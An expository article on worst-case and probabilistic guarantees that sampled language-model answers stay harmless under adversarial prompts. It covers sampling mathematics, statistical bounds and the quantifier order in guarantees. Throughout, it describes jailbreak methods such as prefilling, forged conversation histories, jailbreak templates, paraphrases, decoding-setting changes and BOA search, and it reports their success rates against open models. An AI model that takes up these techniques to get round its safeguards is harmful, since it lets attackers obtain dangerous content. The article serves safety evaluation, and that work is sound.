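# Worst-case guarantees for sampled language-model outputs under adversarial prompts

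## How a language model samples an answer, and what an attacker controls

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next piece, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a developer who promises that a model will not write instructions for a bomb is making a claim about probabilities. Some people look for a wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets the model to write the forbidden text anyway. A guarantee against jailbreaks has to hold for prompts that attackers choose as well as for those that ordinary users send.

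### From a prompt to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each step the network reads the prompt and the answer so far and computes one real number z(v), the logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

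P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

Software usually adjusts these probabilities before sampling. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. A T below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncation discards unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, typically 0.9 to 0.95 (this p is unrelated to the harm probability below).

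Suppose a model has just read a harmful request and can begin its answer with only one of three tokens. "I" and "That" lead into a refusal, and "Sure" leads into compliance. The numbers in this example are invented, but real systems do the same arithmetic.

| Opening token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.703 | 0.909 |
| That | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.222 | 0.091 |
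| Sure | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0 |

The low temperature cuts the probability of compliance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000, and the high temperature raises it to about 1 in 13. Only truncation makes it exactly zero. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that temperature leaves every token with a positive probability. A harmful text is a string of tokens, so a model that samples without truncation or any other filter gives every harmful text within its length limit a positive, though often extremely small, probability after every prompt.

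The order of temperature and truncation also matters. Aboulalaâ gives the convention as temperature first, whereas the sampling algorithm printed in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) truncates first. With T = 2 and top-p 0.95 in the example, truncating first removes "Sure". If temperature is applied first, "I" and "That" together reach only 0.926, so "Sure" survives with probability 0.074. An answer can therefore be possible on one service and impossible on another with the same advertised settings.

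As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In exact arithmetic it returns one answer per prompt, but rounding and the batching of users' requests on a shared server can still change the result (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*).

### The answer as a function f(x, r)

To draw a token, the software lays the candidates end to end along a segment of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks a point on the segment uniformly at random. In the T = 1 column above, "I" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.90, "That" the stretch from 0.90 to 0.99, and "Sure" the rest, so a point at 0.40 gives "I" and a point at 0.995 gives "Sure". The network then processes the lengthened text and computes a new segment, and the software picks a new point. Aboulalaâ stresses that the random points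 are independent of one another and carry no information about language. Because of that independence, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern serving software uses a different method because it runs faster on graphics chips. The software adds independent random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

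With either recipe, the random numbers are the only source of chance, so fixing them fixes the answer. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) formalizes this as a deterministic map from a sequence of noise to a generated text. In practice the numbers come from a short seed. The pseudocode in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) hashes the seed together with a token's position in the text to get the dart for that position. Karvonen and colleagues tested how far this holds on real hardware, aiming to catch providers who quietly serve a degraded model. When a second party recomputed the choices from the same seed, it got the same token more than 98% of the time. The mismatches came from rounding in the logits.

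So write x for the prompt and r for the randomness, meaning either the whole list of darts u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on or the seed that generates it. Let g be the rule that picks one token from a text and a dart. Then

y₁ = g(x, u₁), y₂ = g(x y₁, u₂), y₃ = g(x y₁ y₂, u₃), …

until a token that marks the end, and the answer is f(x, r) = y₁y₂y₃… The model's weights, the temperature, the truncation rule and the length limit are all inside f, and changing any of them gives a different f. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response as L(P; φ), with P the prompt and φ the configuration, and drop the φ when they consider only one configuration. An attack, in their account, may change φ, for instance the decoding settings, instead of rewording the prompt.

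The dart recipe and the Gumbel recipe are different functions f. They map different seeds to a given answer but give that answer the same total probability. As long as nobody knows r and every query gets new randomness, the difference doesn't matter.

### The harmful set, the judge and the harm probability

A guarantee needs a list, at least in principle, of what it excludes. Call this the harmful set, H. Strictly, H depends on the prompt as well, since "yes, both together" is harmless after a question about pizza toppings and may be lethal after one about medicines. The harm probability of a prompt is the chance that the answer falls in the harmful set:

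p(x) = Pr[f(x, r) ∈ H], where r is random and x stays fixed.

Equivalently, p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers to x. Under ideal greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls it an elicitation probability. Whether a model with a p(x) of one in a thousand counts as safe depends on how safety is defined.

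Nobody can write H out, so something has to decide membership case by case. That is the judge: a person, a keyword search or, most often, another language model. Angell and colleagues use a model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would have given a different H and different values of p(x). Chouldechova and colleagues insist on separating the judge from the criterion it stands in for, and give a formula for the gap. If the judge flags a share TPR of truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless ones, the measured rate is on average

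TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

In their example, two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and misses on each. The formula gives a larger relative error when harm is rare. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and the true p(x) is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. If the true p(x) were zero, the measured rate would be 2%. A measured rate of 1% is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is 1% unless someone has checked the judge at that scale. A proof about p(x) is also only as good as the harmful set it uses.

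Even with a perfect judge, p(x) is hard to compute, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) compute only part of the sum. They expand the likeliest next tokens, at most two per step for eight steps, and add up the probability of the branches that a judge labels harmful. Four small open models refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard test set under greedy decoding, but the harmful share of the tree ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. These numbers omit everything outside the tree, and the first eight tokens are weak evidence that a whole answer is harmful. Still, the results show that we can infer little about p(x) from one refusal.

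The other route is to estimate the probability of harm by sampling. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74%. Direct sampling at this scale can't reliably measure probabilities far below one in ten thousand, so they also sampled from a copy of the model deliberately corrupted to produce harm often. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. This worked well where they could check it against brute-force sampling, but they could not check their smallest estimates, around 10⁻⁷ and below, in this way.

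### What an attacker can change

The prompt x is everything the model reads before it starts to answer, which in current products is far more than the last question. According to Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message*, a single request to a Claude model can include a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, documents, search results, tool definitions and tool results.

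Someone with direct access can write nearly all of the prompt. By default the caller sends the full conversation each time, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. An attacker can therefore invent a history in which the model has already complied. Most Claude models up to the 4.5 generation also accept a "prefill", an opening for the answer that the caller writes and the model continues. In the example above, prefilling "Sure" has the same effect as the model sampling it with probability 1. Newer Claude models return an error if the caller sends a prefill. In our notation, a forged history or a prefill is just a particular x, and a provider that refuses prefills makes the set of possible prompts smaller.

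Someone with no access to the model may still write part of x. If the model searches the web, its prompt includes text from the pages it retrieves, and an attacker may have written one of them. The operator then controls one part of x and the attacker another, so a claim about "every prompt" should make clear which part varies. Operators can limit what an attacker can add this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, an organisation's administrators have been able to switch off web page fetching or restrict it to chosen sites since October 2026.

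The caller can sometimes choose the sampling settings as well. In one measurement in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a known attack succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. But when Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed roughly flat, near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. Many requests became less likely to succeed as temperature rose, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. This is what should happen when a higher temperature evens out the probabilities, since harmful answers become more likely where they were unlikely and less likely where they were the most likely answer. Some providers now restrict these settings. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests that try to set temperature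 or truncation. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it themselves controls both the settings and r.

### Worst-case claims

A claim about harm is worst-case over a set of prompts if it holds for each prompt in the set, including the one an attacker would most like to find. For harm probabilities it reads: p(x) ≤ δ for every x in the set, with δ some small number. An average claim allows a few terrible prompts as long as they are rare among the prompts people send. (A claim can also put "for every prompt" before or after "with high probability", and the two orders mean different things.)

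The distinction matters because small changes in wording can change p greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none intended as an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. The smaller estimate is uncertain for the reason given above, but direct sampling can easily confirm a probability near 0.19. A developer who knows p at one prompt therefore knows very little about p at similarly worded prompts.

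Testing cannot establish an upper bound on the risk over all prompts; that requires a proof. The largest Claude models can read a million tokens. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens, a model with that capacity would have 10^4,000,000 possible full-length prompts. Testing some of them shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found. When Kapoor and colleagues wrapped their requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the worst result for each request, their measure rose from 0.002 to 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.004 to 0.907 for Qwen2.5-7B. Another template might raise it further. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates a "worst-query risk" for untried queries, but it assumes they come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an attacker can choose queries from outside that distribution.

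We can check such a bound by hand in a toy system. The prompt x and the seed r are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each value of r is equally likely. If r equals x, the answer is harmful. Otherwise the system prints r, which is harmless. If x = 17, only one of the hundred seeds produces harm, so p(17) = 1/100. Every other prompt also matches exactly one seed, so p(x) is always 1% and an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a different prompt.

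Suppose an attacker who wants the harmful answer chooses x. The bound covers every prompt the attacker could send, but p(x) is a probability over r with x held fixed, and a real attacker may have ways of choosing x that the definition leaves out. The attacker may see some answers before choosing the next prompt, send a great many prompts, or know something about the seed. The system may also use one seed for several answers. We therefore still need to work out what "at most 1%" guarantees against someone who chooses x.

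## What "safe on this prompt" means when the answer is random

Fix the prompt x, the model and the sampling settings, so that only the randomness varies. Even then, "safe on this prompt" can mean at least four things:

- No harmful answer is possible, so p(x) = 0.
- The harm probability p(x) is at most a small number δ.
- No single harmful answer has a probability above a threshold τ.
- The most likely answer is harmless.

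If no harmful answer is possible, the other three claims also hold. Because p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers, if p(x) is at most δ, then no single harmful answer can have a probability above δ. The reverse is false, because an enormous number of harmful answers, each with a probability of at most δ, can add up to more than δ. Three invented prompts show how much the claims can differ.

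| Prompt | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | p(x) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million, each 10⁻⁹ | one refusal, 0.999 | 0.001 | harmless |
| B | 990 million, each 10⁻⁹ | one refusal, 0.01 | 0.99 | harmless |
| C | one, 10⁻⁵ | 10 million, each about 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 | harmful |

With τ = 10⁻⁸, prompts A and B both pass the threshold test, even though A gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times and B almost every time. Prompt C fails the test and its most likely answer is harmful, but it is by far the least dangerous of the three.

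Probabilities this small are normal for long texts. A model that gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9 gives the whole answer a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Changing a synonym or reordering a list creates another answer, so a harmful recipe has a vast number of versions.

### Making harmful answers impossible

Plain sampling can produce any string. Truncation rules some strings out, but top-k and top-p choose which tokens to keep by probability alone, as their formal definitions in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) show. They can therefore drop harmless tokens and keep harmful ones. Even with k = 50, top-k still allows about 10³⁴⁰ different texts of 200 tokens.

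Masking instead removes tokens that would break a rule about content. Before each draw, the software sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If the rule is "the answer contains none of the email addresses on this list", a program can check it exactly, and p(x) is then zero for every seed and every prompt. The program also has to look ahead, because a text can reach a point from which no permitted ending exists. *ChopChop* (2025), which describes a framework for constraining model output, includes a proof that every valid answer ordinary decoding could produce remains possible, with at least its original probability, if the program never rejects a beginning that could still lead to a valid answer.

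The extra probability can go to a paraphrase of a forbidden phrase. Suppose a model opens with "Here" half the time, and from there writes the phrase with probability 0.999 and an unlisted paraphrase of it with probability 0.001. The mask makes the listed phrase impossible and raises the paraphrase's overall probability from 0.0005 to 0.5, a thousandfold increase.

So masking delivers the strongest of the four claims only for harmful sets that a program can recognise, and nobody has such a program for "text that would help a poisoner". The mask is also part of the serving software, and *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove such filters.

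### The most likely answer and the likeliest harmful one

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and so may not even return the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "I" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.4. "I" leads to ten equally likely refusals, each with an overall probability of 0.06. "Sure" leads to only one answer, which is harmful and has an overall probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and returns a refusal, although the most likely answer is harmful.

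The gap that Angell and colleagues found between one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones also appears in models other than Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. The safety ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request and less safe after that.

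Instead of sampling, one can search for a harmful answer that is likely enough to matter. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the jailbreak oracle problem. The task is to determine, for a given model, prompt, decoding method, judge and threshold τ, whether any harmful answer has probability at least τ. The paper's program, BOA, first samples ten answers. If none qualifies, it explores the tree of possible continuations, trying first the branches that a scoring model rates most promising. It stops when it finds a harmful answer, runs out of branches above the threshold, or reaches ten minutes.

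Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 128 harmful requests and eight open models with their default sampling settings. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a harmful answer. Plain sampling processed as many tokens as BOA did.

| Model | Plain sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 14.1% | 21.1% |
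| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.9% | 7.0% |

Decoding settings mattered more than the choice of search. For Llama 3.1 (8B), switching from top-p to top-k sampling raised the figure from 24% to over 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that word, while top-k keeps k tokens however unlikely they are.

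When BOA finds a jailbreak, it prints the harmful answer, and p(x) must be at least as large as that answer's probability. A fixed threshold τ would rule out all long answers, so Lin and colleagues set τ to ε times the average probability that the model gives to the first n tokens of its answers, where n is the length of the candidate. They ran the main test with ε = 10⁻⁴ and describe this as a jailbreak that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but a single answer at the threshold can be much rarer. If the average is 10⁻⁶, τ is 10⁻¹⁰, and that answer would appear about once in ten billion draws. Estimating how often the model gives any harmful answer requires the total probability of all harmful answers, which BOA does not compute.

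A negative result is weaker still. For Llama 3.1 (8B), BOA found a harmful answer to 31 of the 128 requests, ran out of time on 89, and finished the search without finding one on only 8. Lin and colleagues therefore call it a tool for falsifying safety claims, not a verifier. Even a finished search would show only that no single harmful answer has a probability above τ, and prompts A and B would both pass.

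The judge can also make mistakes. In a speed test, BOA examined about 9,700 candidate texts per request, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand would flag about ten in that many harmless texts. In another test, on Llama 2, the discovery rate ranged from 53% to 70% depending on which language model was the judge, and Lin and colleagues kept the judge with the highest rate. A higher rate may reflect a better search or a more lenient judge.

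### Adding up the harmful answers

Bounding p(x) itself requires adding up probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues attempt this with an eight-step tree, keeping two tokens at each step, or only one if it already covers 99% of the probability. If the kept tokens always covered at least 99%, the tree would hold at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the probability of all eight-token beginnings. That guarantee doesn't hold when two tokens cover less than 99%.

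Mistral-7B had by far the largest harmful share with plain requests, but both Qwen models had larger shares with the worst jailbreak template for each request. Their shares were about 0.91, compared with 0.782 for Mistral-7B.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared the tree with full answers. For each model, they drew 100 answers to each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. For a given request, the template with the most harmful mass in the tree succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a template picked at random. The harmful mass in the tree is therefore useful for ranking prompts, but it is not an estimate of p(x) or an upper bound on it.

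Wadhwa and colleagues do compute an upper bound. Their program starts with all of the probability unresolved. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and adds the lengthened texts to the pile. When a text is complete, the judge labels it. At any moment,

(probability of answers labelled harmful) ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 − (probability of answers labelled harmless).

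Given the judge, both inequalities are certain no matter when the program stops. The gap between the two bounds equals the unresolved probability.

Many tiny probabilities are a problem in practice as well as in arithmetic. In a test on toxic language with answers of at most 32 tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues aimed to resolve every text with a probability above 0.001. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on p(x) averaged 0.092 and 0.316 over 300 prompts. The unresolved texts were individually very unlikely but together held 22% of the probability on average. If "safe" means that p(x) is at most 10%, the program proved 142 of the 300 prompts safe and 54 unsafe, and could not decide the other 104. For Gemma-3-12B, it proved 281 unsafe and one safe. Each prompt takes about two minutes, but the work grows quickly with the length of the answer, and the bounds apply only to sampling at temperature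 1 without truncation.

### What n clean samples prove

Sampling works for answers of any length, at the price of a small chance that the resulting bound is wrong. Draw n answers to the same prompt independently and count the k that the judge labels harmful. The count follows the binomial distribution, and statisticians have had an exact method for turning it into bounds since 1934, the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end p_U is the solution of

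Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, …, k,

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. In words, p_U is the harm probability at which a count of k or lower would have a chance of only α/2. The lower end is the harm probability at which a count of k or higher would have that chance. With α = 0.05 the result is a 95% confidence interval. Ten harmful answers in 10,000, for example, give an interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

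The case that developers hope for is k = 0. The lower end is then zero, and if only the upper end matters, the whole of α can go to that side. The equation shrinks to (1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Three hundred clean answers support a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, keep α/2 even when k is zero, which gives about 3.7/n.

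A statement such as "with 95% confidence, the harm probability is at most 1%" contains two probabilities. The 1% limits the chance that a user gets a harmful answer, while the 95% describes the test: if a developer ran it many times, at least 95% of the runs would produce a true bound. Suppose the real harm probability of each of 1,000 prompts is exactly 1%, and the developer draws 300 answers to each. About 49 of the prompts will give no harmful answer, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049, and the developer will report a bound slightly below 1% for each of them. These reports will all be wrong, and the developer won't be able to tell from the data. The statement also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that p(x) is below 1%, because that would require an assumption about how likely different values of p(x) were before the test.

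The required number of clean draws is roughly ln(1/α)/δ, so tightening the bound δ takes many more draws than raising the confidence 1 − α. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at δ = 1% raises the number from 300 to about 690, while going from δ = 1% to δ = 0.1% at 95% confidence raises it from 300 to 3,000. A claim of "99.9% confidence" therefore doesn't show how safe a model is unless it also gives δ. The developer must also fix the number of draws n in advance, because someone who keeps drawing new batches of 300 until one comes out clean will eventually get a clean batch, even with a harm probability of 5%.

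### Harm too rare to sample

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reliably measuring a probability near 10⁻⁵ may take about a million direct samples. It also cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If each message had a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, there would be about 2,500 harmful answers a day, so developers have reason to care about probabilities that direct sampling can barely measure.

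Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on p(x). They count an answer as harmful once a harmful passage appears in it, whatever follows. The total probability of any set of harmful beginnings, none of which extends another, is therefore a lower bound on p(x), and it holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level. Their program looks for such beginnings by following branches where the network's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. If that resemblance is a poor guide, the bound is smaller but still valid.

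One experiment tested Phi-4 with a request for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens. At temperature 1 with top-k at 10, direct sampling produced no harmful answers. This gave an upper bound of 0.264 on the probability of a harmful answer, which is the bound that about 12 clean answers give. The search gave a lower bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, about thirteen orders of magnitude below the upper bound. For a similar request to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was 0.052.

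Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. This is right if "safe" means that harm is impossible. If it means that harm is rare, a lower bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the probability of harm is no evidence against safety, because an event with that probability would occur about once in 48 years at 2.5 billion messages a day. They counted an answer as harmful only if it contained one of three listed chemical names.

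Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate p(x) itself. They make a corrupted copy of the model by removing part of an internal signal linked to refusal, then blend it with the original so that every answer the original can give stays possible. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples from the copy gave estimates that agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be badly off. Suppose there are two harmful answers. The first has a probability of 10⁻⁷ under the original and 0.5 under the copy, and the second has 10⁻⁴ under the original but only 10⁻⁶ under the copy. The true p(x) is about 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 draws from the copy, the second answer has a 99.9% chance of never appearing, and the estimate is then about 10⁻⁷,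 a thousand times too low. If it does appear, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. A small estimate can therefore mean that harm is rare, or that the copy rarely produces the harmful answers the original is most likely to give.

Yang and colleagues tested their version on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average, with 128 samples each. That is impressive precision for so few samples, but an estimate with that much error is not a certificate. Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a copy. They pause at intervals, duplicate the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful, and reduce their weights to compensate.

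Angell and colleagues could test paraphrases on a large scale because their estimates take little compute. Grok-3 wrote the paraphrases but refused for four of the 313 requests, which left 309. The next table adds five cases to the Phi-4 result on xenophobic attitudes and compares the original wording of each request with the worst of its 25 paraphrases.

| Request | Model | Original | Worst paraphrase |
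|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior over gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the tiny estimates on the left may be too low, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the effect also appeared in a direct check. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from the unmodified models to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even if a developer draws three million harmless answers to one wording, the resulting bound may not hold when a user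 asks the same thing in other words.

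## The order of "for every prompt" and "with high probability"

A bound on the probability of harm from one prompt is of little use when rewording the prompt can multiply that probability a thousandfold, so a safety guarantee has to cover a whole set of prompts. The order of "for every prompt" and "with high probability" in such a guarantee changes its meaning. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and exactly one wins. For every ticket, with high probability that ticket loses. But it is false that with high probability every ticket loses, because one always wins. Likewise, a model can be very likely to answer each prompt in a large set harmlessly and still be likely to give a harmful answer to at least one of them.

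### Four guarantees

The model, its sampling settings, the set H of harmful outputs and the set of prompts that people may send are all fixed. The set of prompts is finite because a model can read only a limited number of tokens. The seed r is random and independent of the prompt, and δ is the risk that the guarantee allows.

| Guarantee | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | for all x and all r: f(x, r) ∉ H | No seed gives a harmful answer to any prompt. |
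| All prompts at once | Pr[for all x: f(x, r) ∉ H] ≥ 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ, the seed is one for which no prompt gets a harmful answer. |
| Prompt by prompt | for all x: Pr[f(x, r) ∈ H] ≤ δ | Every prompt has a harm probability p(x) of at most δ. |
| Average | average of p(x) over x from D ≤ δ | For prompts drawn from a stated distribution D, the harm probability is at most δ on average. |

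Suppose the system has just drawn the seed r for its next answer. Under the all-prompts-at-once guarantee, except with probability δ, that seed would give a harmless answer to every possible prompt, even though the user will send only one. Under the prompt-by-prompt guarantee, the seed is very likely to give a harmless answer to the prompt that does arrive, provided nobody chose that prompt with the seed in mind. The guarantee a developer needs therefore depends on what the attacker knows about r.

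Most published bounds for language models belong to the lower half of the table. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the copying of protected text, gives a prompt-by-prompt bound. After any prompt, the probability of any text is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a safe reference model. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many answers a model will give before the first unsafe one. Its predictions hold at a chosen rate, such as 90%, so its guarantee is an average one.

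Computer scientists make the same distinction for sketches, which are small random summaries of a large database that can answer questions about it. In *Space Lower Bounds for Itemset Frequency Sketches*, Liberty, Mitzenmacher and colleagues (2014) call a sketch "for all" if with high probability it answers every question correctly, and "for each" if it answers any given question correctly with high probability. They warn that a "for each" sketch may be very unlikely to answer all the questions correctly. *High-Dimensional Geometric Streaming in Polynomial Space* (2022) defines both kinds with the same success probability, 2/3. The two formulas differ only in whether "for each x" is outside the brackets of Pr, as in the "for each" definition, or inside them, as in the "for all" definition.

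A "for all" guarantee can require far more memory than a "for each" guarantee. *On Sketching Quadratic Forms* (2015) studies sketches used to answer questions about the connections in a network with n nodes. If the tolerated error is 1/√n, a "for each" sketch takes about n^1.5 bits and a "for all" sketch takes about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million nodes, that is about a billion bits for the first and a trillion for the second.

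### Why each guarantee implies the next, and not the reverse

Each guarantee in the table implies the one below it. If no seed ever produces harm, the probability that the seed is harmless for all prompts is 1, which is at least 1 − δ for any δ. Under the all-prompts-at-once guarantee, the seeds that give a harmful answer to at least one prompt have a total probability of at most δ. For any prompt x, these include every seed that gives a harmful answer to x, so p(x) is at most δ. This is the prompt-by-prompt guarantee with the same δ. Finally, if every p(x) is at most δ, so is the average of p(x) over any distribution D.

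A grid with a row for each of 100 prompts and a column for each of 100 equally likely seeds shows why none of these steps works in reverse. A cell is coloured if that seed gives a harmful answer to that prompt. The certain guarantee allows no coloured cells. The all-prompts-at-once guarantee allows coloured cells in at most a share δ of the columns. The prompt-by-prompt guarantee allows up to a share δ of the cells in each row to be coloured, in any columns. The average guarantee limits only the total, with each row weighted by how often people send that prompt.

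Here are three ways of colouring exactly 100 of the 10,000 cells. The averages assume that people send all prompts equally often.

| Coloured cells | Rule | Average harm | Largest p(x) | Chance that some prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | Seed 0 harms on every prompt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The diagonal | Seed r harms only on prompt x = r | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| One row | Prompt 0 gets harm from every seed | 1% | 100% | 100% |

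The column system meets the all-prompts-at-once guarantee with δ = 1%, but not the guarantee that holds with certainty, because when the seed is 0, even a question about pizza toppings gets a harmful answer.

In the diagonal system, a toy example, the answer is harmful if the seed equals the prompt. Every prompt has a risk of exactly 1%, so the system meets the prompt-by-prompt guarantee. But each of the hundred seeds fails on the prompt with the same number, so no seed is harmless for every prompt, and the all-prompts-at-once guarantee fails for every δ below 1.

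In the row system, the average harm is 1%, and an attacker who knows about prompt 0 succeeds every time. The bad prompt could be much rarer in a real product. If it makes up one in a billion messages and always leads to a harmful output, it adds only 10⁻⁹ to the average.

A bound of δ on the average harm probability does limit the harm probability of common prompts. A prompt x that makes up a share D(x) of messages contributes D(x) · p(x) to the average, so p(x) can be at most δ/D(x). If δ is one in a million, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of messages has a harm probability of at most 0.1%, but a prompt that makes up a millionth or less could cause harm every time.

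### Prime numbers and the wrong guarantee

Cryptographic software often has to check whether a large number is prime, and its developers have confused these guarantees. A common method, the Miller-Rabin test, picks a random number called a base and checks an arithmetic condition that every prime satisfies. A composite (non-prime) number passes with probability at most 1/4 for each random base, so it passes for t bases with probability at most (1/4)ᵗ. For forty bases, this bound is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. The bound holds for every composite number, so it is a prompt-by-prompt guarantee in which the number under test is the prompt, the bases are the seed, and the "harm" is that a composite passes.

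If the number being tested is random, far fewer bases give the same 2⁻⁸⁰ error bound, but only on average over numbers. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when an attacker supplies the number. OpenSSL, a widely used library, used the average bound to choose its number of bases, with fewer for larger numbers. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2048-bit composites that OpenSSL declared prime with probability 1/16.

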